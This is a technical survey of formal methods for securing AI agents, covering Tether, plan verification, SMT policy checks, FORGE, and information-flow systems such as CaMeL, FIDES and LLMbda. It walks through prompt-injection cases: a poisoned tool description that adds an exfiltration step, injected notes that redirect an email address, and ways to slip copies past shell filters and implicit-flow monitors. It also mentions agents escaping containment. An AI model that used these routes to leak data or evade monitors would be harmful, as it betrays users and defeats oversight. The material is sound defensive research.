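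Verifiers can't catch such errors by themselves. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that a contract that omits a constraint still passes verification. Checking only a specification's structure can miss errors too. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that a tautology can pass such a check if it has a name. Ordinary tests can help. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Dafny accepted code with overly weak conditions written by Claude Opus 4.5, but test cases with known answers exposed the weak conditions.

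### Does the guarantee survive a more capable model?

In the abstract of a talk on the work, Moon says the proof applies to any system, even a superintelligent or adversarial one. This is true of the theorem, which covers every `Action` value any model could return. Defences that train the model to resist attacks lack this property, because a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

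The theorem starts from actions, but a language model produces text, which a parser must first turn into an `Action`. The parser and a small piece of connecting code belong to the trusted base, so the proof would not cover a bug there that allowed code embedded in a strange output to run.

The guarantee also assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect on the outside world passes through the typed interface. Whether a way around the interface exists doesn't depend on the model, but a more capable agent is more likely to find one. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly ten years. A weak agent would probably never have found it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

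Moon and Varshney reply that the remaining gaps are in ordinary software, where engineers can find and repair them whatever the model's abilities. That seems right, but engineers have to repair a gap before an agent finds it. The theorem is true however capable the model is, but a user has less reason to trust its assumptions when the model is stronger. A stronger model can also do more harm with permitted actions, for instance by writing Michelle a persuasive but false note.

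Other verified frameworks depend on similar assumptions. *L3M* (2026) proves properties of a full agent framework and states each dependence on the outside world as an assumption. *Agenra* (2026) has a proved core that checks every tool call while the agent runs. Its guarantees still depend on the Python code around the core, the declarations about data sources and the behaviour of the tools. If the task requires a person's approval, the core confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but cannot check whether the person judged well.

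### What a shell does to the proof

The proof may also guarantee little because the interface is too broad. Suppose Michelle's firm adds a shell to the list of allowed tools. A shell runs any command written in text, so the model can now output `cat /payroll/2026.csv`, which prints a file outside her folder. The framework records a call to an allowed tool and no read event, so the policy permits it. The old proof still holds, but the folder rule no longer limits what the agent can read. As Moon and Varshney put it, a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the shell.

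If a narrow interface has no action for deleting files, the model cannot request a deletion, and the proof needs no case for it. Much of the protection therefore comes from what the framework's author leaves out. Michelle's assistant can work without a shell, but a programmer's agent needs one to run tests, install packages and start programs that nobody listed in advance.

Filtering commands by their text doesn't solve this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may read a confidential inventory, `data/servers.csv`, and may upload status reports, but must not upload the inventory. A rule that checks for the exact `cp` command that copies the inventory over the report would miss the same copy made with `cat` and a redirection, or inside a Python script. The agent could then upload the "report". Checking the text of the upload command wouldn't help either,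 because it is the same whether the file contains a status report or the inventory.

### Tether: checking what a command did

Tether, built mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves the shell in place and examines the effects of each command. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so that changes don't reach the real files. It also records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or make a connection. It infers a sequence of abstract actions from these calls, using 11 kinds of action such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. A policy engine written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then allows or denies the actions. If the engine allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

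Network requests can't wait that long because a program may need the reply to continue. Tether's proxy holds each request, checks everything the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it.

The engine keeps a label on every file. Labels for secrecy run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and labels for integrity are Trusted or Untrusted. A full label is a pair with one of each. The pairs form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above both, called their join and written ⊔. For example:

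(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

So a mixture is as secret as its most secret part and as untrustworthy as its least trustworthy part. Tether also keeps a label T for everything the agent has read into its own context, and a record of whether it has administrator rights. With σ(f) for the label on the contents of file f, the main updates are:

- `read(f)`: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
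- `write(f)`: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
- `copy(f, g)`: σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ the location label of g's folder

Copying leaves T unchanged, since the agent moves the contents without seeing them. In the inventory example, the report starts as Public, and the agent is allowed to upload it. After the copy, the report is Sensitive, so a rule that allows uploads only of Public files blocks the upload. The rule still works if the agent copies the contents through any number of temporary files. A policy that instead searches a log of past events needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns, which still miss longer chains.

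A rule in Tether's policy language names a kind of action and a condition on labels or on membership of a list. It allows the action if the condition holds and denies it otherwise. A single denial overrides any number of permissions. A policy can be built from smaller ones, using `require` for a policy that must also allow the action and `grant` for one that may allow actions no local rule covers. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that no later rule can bypass a required policy, that rule order makes no difference, and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

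### What the proof about Tether covers

The policy in Sistla and colleagues' experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, too many for a reader to be confident that the rules leave no gaps. They therefore proved that seven invariants of the policy hold for every starting state and every sequence of allowed abstract actions, however long. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

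One invariant keeps Secret data out of the context of any agent that starts without Secret data. Another keeps Secret data within the local machine or network and lets Sensitive data reach only local hosts and the application's own services. A third protects system files, apart from listed exceptions. Once an agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, two more invariants prevent it from gaining administrator rights and from changing protected files other than caches. The remaining two concern lists of blocked and allowed hosts.

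For secrets, the proofs define the flow of data separately from the labels. If they relied on the labels, an update rule that wrongly dropped one could make a leak appear compliant. But some of the guarantees, much like the condition on `tool_calls`, restrict nothing until someone fills in the details. The default list of blocked hosts is empty, and the default list of allowed hosts accepts every host. A file that matches no labelling pattern counts as Public and Trusted, so the proof places no limit on uploading an unlabelled private diary.

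The proof also takes abstract actions as given, and the step that infers them from system calls is unproved. If Tether fails to detect a copy, the copy doesn't get the data's label, and the engine correctly applies the policy to an incorrect record of what happened. Sistla and colleagues tested this step by generating chains of file operations with known results and running them in many different ways. They also had an AI agent attack the system. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero, counting only actions of the kinds Tether can model. The trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool and the proxy.

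When the system calls don't show whether data moved, Tether assumes it did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This guards against missed leaks but produces false alarms. For example, a search through all files with `grep -r` also opens the secret ones, and Tether then behaves as if the agent had read them.

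On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. In most of those false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which some users would want to know about. Sistla and colleagues also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%.

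The comparison favours Tether because the researchers chose runs that Tether can trace and had used benchmark runs to refine the policy. They left out runs with background processes and database queries, whose effects Tether does not model, though a stricter policy could block such operations. They also judge that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a language model to inspect the content. For example, an agent can follow all 24 rules and still plant a flaw in code it is allowed to edit.

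## Can a plan or a permission be proved safe before it is used?

Tether can determine what a command does only by running it. If the agent instead writes its whole plan in a language simple enough to analyse, a verifier can check the plan before any tool runs. A verifier can also check a set of permissions, for example to determine whether a proposed change would let the agent do something new.

### Writing the plan before reading the mail

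In the scheme that Meijer proposes, the model doesn't call `fetch_mail` when Michelle asks for a summary of her mail. It writes a short program in which each step names a tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the next step. Simplified, the program is:

1. `emails = fetch_mail()`
2. `summary = summarize_emails(emails)`
3. `return summary`

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the steps. The model finishes the plan before the interpreter fetches the mail, so the attacker's email about compliance cannot add a step. Step 2 uses a language model that reads the email and may be misled by it, but if that model has no tools, the worst it can do is write a bad summary. To guard against that, Meijer relies on conventional defences, such as telling the summariser to mark suspicious messages.

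An attacker can still reach the plan through the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it writes anything. In Meijer's example, the description of the mail-fetching tool tells the model to send summaries of all emails to an outside address, threatens severe consequences if it doesn't, and adds that the user would only find this annoying. The model obeys, and the plan gains a step before the last one:

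`send_email(outside_address, summary)`

To catch this, the firm writes a rule with a source and a sink. The source is the result of fetching mail, and the sink is the body of any email to an address outside the firm. The verifier treats the plan as a graph, with an arrow from each value to everything the plan computes from it, and searches for a path from source to sink. In the uncorrupted plan, the arrows run from `emails` to `summary` to Michelle's screen. The corrupted plan adds an arrow from `summary` to the body of the outside email. The verifier finds this path and rejects the plan before the interpreter fetches any mail. It checks only where values go, so the reason the plan gives for the extra step makes no difference. Meijer suggests using tools such as CodeQL, which programmers already use to find paths like this in source code.

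A verifier is sound if it never accepts anything that breaks the policy, and complete if it accepts everything that obeys the policy. A verifier that uses path search is usually incomplete. If Michelle wants to tell an outside supplier how many emails she received this week, the plan contains a path from her inbox to the supplier, so the verifier rejects the plan even though the number is probably harmless.

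The rule also has to describe the firm's addresses correctly. Meijer's rule lists them as `*.valleysharks.com`. Read as an ordinary wildcard pattern, this requires a dot before the firm's name, so `anna@valleysharks.com` would count as an outsider and Michelle couldn't send a summary to a colleague. Someone would soon complain about this mistake because it blocks legitimate email. A missing sink is worse, because a rule that covers only email allows a plan that leaks data through a web request, as EchoLeak did.

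### Deleting two files

Suppose Michelle asks the assistant to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The `delete_file` tool accepts patterns, and the model plans the single call `delete_file("*.txt")` because it is shorter than two separate calls. That call would also delete her `thesis.txt`.

To reject this plan, the verifier needs a description of the task and of the tool. Programmers write such descriptions as postconditions, which state what must be true after a step. Let F be the set of files beforehand and F′ the set afterwards. The obvious postcondition for the tool is:

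for all files f, if f matches the pattern, then f ∉ F′

For the task, it is:

foo.txt ∉ F′ and bar.txt ∉ F′

Both names match `*.txt`, so the tool's postcondition guarantees that both files will be gone, and the verifier accepts the plan. Meijer points out that the plan is correct by this standard, because the task's postcondition does not protect the other files. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this kind of difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

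These postconditions also lead the verifier to reject the plan Michelle wanted. After `delete_file("foo.txt")`, `foo.txt` is gone. The postcondition of the second call guarantees only that `bar.txt` is gone and doesn't rule out that the call restores `foo.txt`, so the verifier can't prove that both files are gone at the end.

The remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. Meijer adds one to the tool:

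for all files f that do not match the pattern, f ∈ F′ exactly when f ∈ F

The verifier can now accept the two separate calls, because `foo.txt` doesn't match the pattern `bar.txt` and so stays deleted. Meijer writes that the `*.txt` plan now fails, but that takes a second frame condition, on the task:

for all files f other than foo.txt and bar.txt, f ∈ F′ exactly when f ∈ F

Without it, losing `thesis.txt` still breaks no requirement. Adding it would require the verifier to prove that `thesis.txt` survives, but the tool's postcondition guarantees that it doesn't. The proof fails even if the folder contains no other text files today, because it has to hold for every possible folder. A test in a folder with just the two files would have passed.

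| Frame condition on | One call with `*.txt` | Two separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accepted | Rejected |
| The tool only | Accepted | Accepted |
| The task only | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Rejected | Accepted |

The tool's conditions only have to be written once, but the task's conditions have to be written for every request. If the model writes them, it may misread Michelle's request the same way in both the conditions and the plan, and the plan will then pass verification. Some requests, such as "delete the drafts I don't need", don't specify exactly which files they cover.

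The two frame conditions still leave a gap, because they only concern which files exist. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on a talk by Meijer, recounts that Claude Code ran a command that blanked one of his source files while he was preparing his slides. The file still existed, so these conditions would not have ruled this out. A better frame condition would also require the contents of every other file to stay the same.

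### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Many tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If Michelle says "reply to whoever asked for a meeting", the assistant has to read her mail to find the recipient. An agent looking for a bug has to see the error message before it can choose which file to open.

Part of the answer is that a plan can contain instructions for data that nobody has seen yet. AI Engineer shows this with a small language in Lean. A plan in this language either finishes with an answer, reads a file and continues, or removes a file and continues. What follows a reading step is a function, which takes the file's contents and returns the rest of the plan. Two rules define "no deletion":

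- A plan that finishes with an answer contains no deletion.
- A plan that reads a file contains no deletion if, for every possible text the file might contain, the rest of the plan contains none.

No rule covers plans that remove a file, so nobody can prove "no deletion" for them. It can be proved for a plan that reads a source file and reports how many characters it has. Whatever text the file contains, the rest of the plan only finishes with an answer, so by the first rule it contains no deletion, and by the second rule neither does the whole plan. Because the proof covers every possible text, it holds even if the file contains an injected instruction.

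The model may write both the plan and its proof, because a checker validates the proof before the interpreter runs the plan. Researchers developed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. AI Engineer notes that the proof in this example doesn't show that the plan keeps secrets or reads only appropriate files, and that its guarantee would fail if the interpreter secretly deleted files while reading them. If the language also had an action for writing files, a plan could blank a file without violating "no deletion".

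Conditions in a plan help with Michelle's meeting request too. The plan can extract the sender's address and have the assistant send the reply if the address is at her firm, or ask Michelle if it isn't. The verifier doesn't need to know the address, because the plan reaches the sending step only when the condition holds. Meijer compares such checks, which are left until the plan runs, with the ones that Java and .NET make while a program runs.

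Meijer also argues that verification avoids the need to undo half-finished work. This is only partly true when some checks are left until the plan runs, because a failed check can still stop the plan halfway. A designer can reduce the damage by putting those checks before the first irreversible step.

The bug hunt is harder because the agent may need a new plan after every file it reads. The model writes its second plan after reading untrusted content, so an attacker may influence that plan. The firm's standing rules still apply to it, provided that the verifier keeps a record of what the agent read under the first plan. But if the model also writes the task's conditions, the attacker may influence those too, and they no longer protect anything. If the agent needs a new plan for every action, the verifier does little more than a runtime monitor. The scheme's advantage over a monitor therefore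 depends on how much of a task the model can plan before it reads untrusted content.

### Comparing two sets of permissions

The rules themselves can also contain mistakes, especially when language models write or edit them. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which developers use to write conditions such as who may deploy a program. One of its examples starts with a rule that allows ports 80 and 443, two numbered channels for network traffic, but only in production, the live system that customers use. An AI agent shortens the rule. Write prod for "the request concerns production":

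Old = (prod ∧ port = 80) ∨ (prod ∧ port = 443)

New = (prod ∧ port = 80) ∨ port = 443

The agent dropped the brackets, and CEL applies "and" before "or", so the production condition no longer covers port 443. To find out whether the new rule allows any request that the old one forbade, the verifier looks for a request that satisfies:

New ∧ ¬Old

A request can satisfy New in two ways. If it concerns production and port 80, it also satisfies Old, so it can't be a counterexample. If it concerns port 443, Old is false exactly when prod is false. The request with prod = false and port = 443 is therefore a counterexample, because the new rule allows it and the old one didn't.

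Programs that do this search are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. One part of the solver handles the logic and treats "port = 80" and "port = 443" as statements that are each true or false. Another part applies a theory, here arithmetic, and rules out combinations in which both are true, since a port can't have two numbers. Other theories cover text and lists. With the brackets restored, no combination works, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that the new rule allows nothing the old one forbade, whatever the port number. The reverse query, Old ∧ ¬New, checks whether the new rule forbids anything the old one allowed. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the rules are equivalent.

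This kind of comparison needs an old rule that someone trusts. Without one, a developer can state an invariant, which Google writes as assumptions and an assertion. In another example, the assumptions are that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy refuses it. The policy's first line wrongly admits any privileged program into production, so the solver finds a request that violates the assertion, an unapproved, privileged production request from a user who belongs to no groups.

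The verifier uses Z3, an SMT solver, and can't settle every question. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the solver has no description of, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". It also examines nested data only to a depth the developer chooses, so that the search ends. Google promises that every violation the verifier reports is a real bug. That spares developers false alarms, but security depends on soundness, which means that the policies the verifier accepts have no violations.

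### Agents that ask for more access

NVIDIA applies the same technique to OpenShell, its software for running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) cites as the precedent work at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on proving properties of access policies. In April 2026, zredlined (2026), a developer on the project, added a prover, also built on Z3, that checks whether a sandbox's policy lets data leave or lets the agent write somewhere it should only read.

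The prover is useful when an agent needs more access. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell denies an agent's network request, the agent can propose a narrow change to the policy, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. Developers with many agents would soon approve such requests without reading them. In May, zredlined added a procedure that runs the prover on each proposed change. If the prover produces no new findings, the gateway approves the change in about a second. Otherwise the proposal goes to a reviewer with the evidence, and the agent waits.

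The query New ∧ ¬Old would be useless here because it would always have a solution. The agent asks for a change after OpenShell refuses a request, and the new policy has to allow that request. The prover therefore has to look for particular kinds of new access, such as a new way for data to leave. "No new findings" means that the change opens none of the routes the prover models. The change still adds access, which may be harmful.

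*feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, by zredlined, describes a base version of the prover that models what programs in the sandbox can do and what GitHub credentials permit. The roadmap leaves for later the permissions of chat services such as Slack, the permissions of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), and reasoning about several sandboxes together. Reasoning across sandboxes matters because one agent might be able to read a secret and another to send messages, with neither policy looking dangerous alone. The prover only examines the policy, and NVIDIA assigns enforcement to a separate supervisor, which checks outgoing requests.

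OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an access-control language from AWS. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) says one reason is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. But a language that is easy to analyse may be unable to express something the policy needs. Sistla and colleagues object that Cedar and OpenShell rely on stateless allowlists, which judge each request without regard to earlier ones. Such a list can't distinguish the two identical uploads in their inventory example, only one of which leaks. Raman expects Cedar to lead to temporal policies, which can depend on the order of events.

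### Rules about what came before

Researchers at Invariant Labs proposed an early system of this kind for agents in 2024. Their paper, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, describes an analyser that checks the agent's current state against written rules before each action and raises an error if the action would break one. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it.

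Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document and a confidential file, then tries to email an outsider. The main rule is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

In words, FORGE denies action `a` if `a` sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted input, and may carry secrets. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a matching pair of rules defines `HasSecret`. The email depends on the supplier's document, so it is tainted, and on the confidential file, so it may carry secrets. It also goes outside, so FORGE blocks it. Each definition refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. The next section discusses this under label tracking.

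Datalog can always decide whether a policy allows a single action, given a finite record. Analysing the policy in advance, for every record that could arise, is harder. Palumbo and colleagues describe offline checks for contradictions, redundant rules and the conditions under which the policy would block an action, but say these checks aren't always complete for recursive rules.

The guarantee that FORGE enforces the policy holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it uses describe events correctly. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on the rule. If a rule denies any action that has no recorded approval, losing the record of an approval only causes a needless refusal. But if FORGE misses the link between the email and the confidential file, `HasSecret` is false and the rule above doesn't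 block the leak.

Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants. They use a language model to translate English rules into Datalog. The translation has no formal guarantee, so they check that each English requirement has a Datalog rule representing it and that each Datalog rule has an English requirement justifying it.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time against agents whose only protection was a prompt that repeated the user's request. Adding FORGE's policy lowered this to 0.9%. The remaining attacks presumably used actions the policy allowed. The policy also reduced the share of tasks agents completed when nobody attacked them from 83.7% to 62.5%. One likely reason is that FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on its entire message history. Once an agent has read both a stranger's document and a secret, the rule above blocks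 every email to an outsider, including harmless ones.

In simulated airline customer service, by contrast, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. The rules there govern, for example, which bookings a customer may cancel. An agent that breaks a rule gets an explanation and can try again.

### Consistent rules and safe behaviour

A proof about a policy and a proof about an agent's behaviour are different results. Write Allow(e) if the policy permits event e, and Good(e) if e meets some requirement, such as "no mail to outsiders". A solver that examines the policy can prove:

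for all e, Allow(e) ⇒ Good(e)

This is a statement about the rules, and it would be true even if nobody had installed them. To conclude anything about an agent, someone also has to establish that:

for every run and every event e that takes effect in it, Allow(e)

The second statement depends on the monitor, the completeness of its view and everything else in the trusted base. Together, the two statements imply that every event that takes effect is Good. A solver can't determine whether Good covers what Michelle cares about.

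Consistency is even weaker than the first statement, because a policy that allows everything contains no contradictions. Suppose Michelle's firm lets her assistant email only colleagues but send calendar invitations to anyone. These rules don't conflict, and a perfect monitor could enforce both, but an injected instruction could still lead the assistant to put her mail summary in the notes of an invitation to an outsider.

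AWS combines the two kinds of check in Greenlight, a service it released in preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Once the company approves the rules, a gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks every tool call against them.

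Before accepting a change, the company can also see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. This makes it fairly easy to notice a rule that would stop legitimate work. Noticing that a rule allows something harmful is harder, because the recorded calls won't include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

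## Can untrusted text be kept from steering an agent or carrying data out?

FORGE's rule about outside email depends on whether untrusted input may have influenced a message and whether the message may carry secrets. Information-flow control tracks both properties for all the data an agent handles. The software labels incoming data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels through every computation, and blocks flows that a policy forbids. Denning worked out the mathematics of such labels for shared computers in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

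### Four labels

A simple scheme for an agent has four labels:

| Label | Example for Michelle's assistant |
|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | Her request for a summary |
| (trusted, secret) | Her own notes on the seed round |
| (untrusted, public) | A web page |
| (untrusted, secret) | Her inbox, which strangers can write to but must not read |

Data may flow only towards more secrecy and less trust. When the assistant combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, as with Tether's files. A text based on both Michelle's notes and a web page is therefore labelled (untrusted, secret).

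Denning derived this structure by requiring the rules to be consistent. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also let it flow from A to C, because a program could send it through B anyway. And if two values may each flow into C, their combination may too, because a program could copy both into C and combine them there.

Real systems often replace "public" and "secret" with a list of permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for combining such lists. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. A trust label can list everyone who may have written the data, and combining two values merges their lists.

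### Checking a tool call

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft give two basic rules for tool calls. A call with consequences may run only if everything that led to it is trusted. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

When Michelle asks for a summary of her mail, the conversation starts as (trusted, public). The result of `fetch_mail` is (untrusted, secret), and once it enters the conversation, the whole conversation has that label. Everything the model writes from then on also gets that label, as in FORGE, because the software can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output. If the model follows the instructions in the email about compliance and calls `send_email` with an outside address, both rules block the call. The assistant can still show Michelle the summary, because Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as having no consequences.

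Each rule gives less protection without the other. With only the rule about readers, an injected instruction could still make the assistant write to Anna, who is allowed to read Michelle's mail, and tell her to cancel a payment. With only the rule about trust, the assistant could leak secrets, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send them.

Together, the rules also block harmless work. Once the assistant has read the inbox, it can't send the summary to Anna even if Michelle asked it to, because the request to send it comes from a conversation that is now untrusted.

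### A planner that never reads the mail

To avoid this, a designer can keep the mail out of the conversation that makes the decisions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. For a summary of the latest email, it works like this:

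1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. As in Meijer's scheme, an instruction hidden in the email can change the summary but can't add a tool call. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

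This pattern protects the choice of tool calls but not the values in them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, relays a counterexample from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there while following its plan exactly. Secrets can leak in a similar way. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which is then sent as planned.

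### Labels inside the plan: CaMeL and FIDES

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, adds labels to the two models. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. For a request to send Bob a reminder, the plan might be:

1. `email = get_last_email()`
2. `address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email)`
3. `send_email(address, "Remember our meeting tomorrow")`

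As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The address comes from an email, so it carries the email's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the policy allows the reminder to be sent if the address is trusted, and otherwise can ask the user to approve it. Meijer's verifier checks the flow of data before the plan starts, whereas CaMeL checks it before each call. CaMeL can therefore use the actual address, but a refusal may stop the plan partway through.

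*SPA* (2026) notes that tagging schemes with such detailed rules have a disadvantage, because the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete instead of on one rule for all flows.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, doesn't need the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES hides a result from the planner, by putting it in a variable, only if showing it would raise the conversation's label. It can also hide individual fields, so the planner might see a message's date but not its text.

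This solves the problem with Anna. The planner fetches the mail into a variable, has a quarantined model summarise it into a second variable, and calls `send_email` with Anna's address and the summary. The call and the recipient are trusted because Michelle's request determined both. The summary is untrusted, but a policy can permit sending it as long as Anna is allowed to read it.

Sometimes the planner needs to know a fact about hidden data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, here yes or no, and records the format in the label. A policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted text, because an attacker controls only one bit. The format limits the attacker's choices but not the damage, since one bit can decide whether a large payment goes out.

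Other tasks need more than one bit of information. If Michelle asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in her to-do app, the planner has to read the tasks to know which tools to call. If someone else may have edited the list, reading it raises the conversation's label, and the rule about trust then blocks most of the work.

### The assignment that never ran

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. It restricts secrets from moving directly into messages, but it doesn't limit what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if the agent greets a supplier only when the company's seed round has closed, the greeting reveals that secret without containing it. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks, known as implicit flows, because preventing them would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

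Denning's example is the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at a nonzero value, its value afterwards reveals whether a was 0. This is true even when the assignment doesn't run, because an unchanged b shows that a was not 0.

Denning describes how Fenton's machine handles this by labelling the program counter, which marks the current position in the program. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, the machine labels the counter secret and refuses to assign to public variables inside that branch. Fenton proved that this is enough if every variable has a fixed label.

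In an agent, labels usually change with the data. It is tempting to let the program assign to a public variable in a secret branch and raise the variable's label to secret. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, show with a two-variable program why this fails. In a version for Michelle's assistant, `closed` is a secret that is true if the round has closed:

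1. `a = true; b = true`
2. `if closed: a = false`
3. `if a: b = false`
4. `if b: send_email(supplier, "Hello")`

| Line | Round closed | Round still open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `a` becomes false and secret | Skipped, so `a` stays true and public |
| 3 | Skipped, so `b` stays true and public | `b` becomes false and public |
| 4 | The email goes out | No email |

The email goes out if and only if the round has closed. In both runs, line 4 tests a value labelled public, so a monitor detects no violation. If the round has closed, `b` should be labelled secret, because its value would have been different if the round had not closed. But only the assignment in line 3 could have raised its label, and that assignment never ran.

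Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this leak in CaMeL's interpreter, using a bank balance as the secret. An attacker would struggle to plant such code, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before any untrusted content is opened. But a malicious tool description could mislead the planner into writing it, and the monitor is supposed to catch bad plans too.

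One remedy is to stop the run just before it assigns to a public variable inside a secret branch. If the round has closed, the program above stops at line 2. Otherwise it runs to the end without sending an email, so the supplier receives nothing in either case. The rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that would overwrite `a` before using it. Austin and Flanagan propose a third label for values that are secret in one run but might have been public in another. A run then stops only if it later uses such a value in certain ways, for example as the condition in line 3.

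### A language for conversations

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every program an agent might write. They designed LLMbda, a calculus, which here means a programming language small enough to have exact rules for every construct. It extends the lambda calculus, in which programs consist of functions and their arguments, with four operations on a conversation with a model:

- `send` adds a message to the conversation.
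- `recv` obtains the model's reply, parses it as code and runs it.
- `fork` runs an expression on a copy of the conversation, keeps the result and discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A program in LLMbda can create a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, and sending the untrusted text to that copy, so the text never enters the main conversation. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas LLMbda lets the programmer choose where to use it.

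Every value has a label, and a conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent in it. Code from a reply runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if an email influenced the reply, everything the code computes is untrusted. The language also stops a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on secret data, which prevents the leak through a skipped assignment.

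Tools check labels with `assert`, which stops the run if a value's label is too high. Garby and colleagues test this on a task in which an agent has to find an email and send a meeting reminder. The email contains an injected request to send a cancellation instead. An agent with a single conversation sends the cancellation. A second agent writes its program first and has a quarantined model extract the sender's address. Its `send_email` tool asserts that the subject and body are trusted, and the agent sends the correct reminder.

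That tool does not check the recipient, which remains untrusted because it came from the email, so an attacker could still redirect the reminder. The label shows this weakness, but the tool's developer has to add the check.

### The noninterference theorem, word by word

The main theorem states that every program in LLMbda satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that run code written by the model.

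*Noninterference* means, as before, that if two inputs look the same to an observer, the results do too. Here the observer can see everything up to some chosen label, so one definition covers both the secrecy and integrity forms. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) credits Goguen and Meseguer with the original definition.

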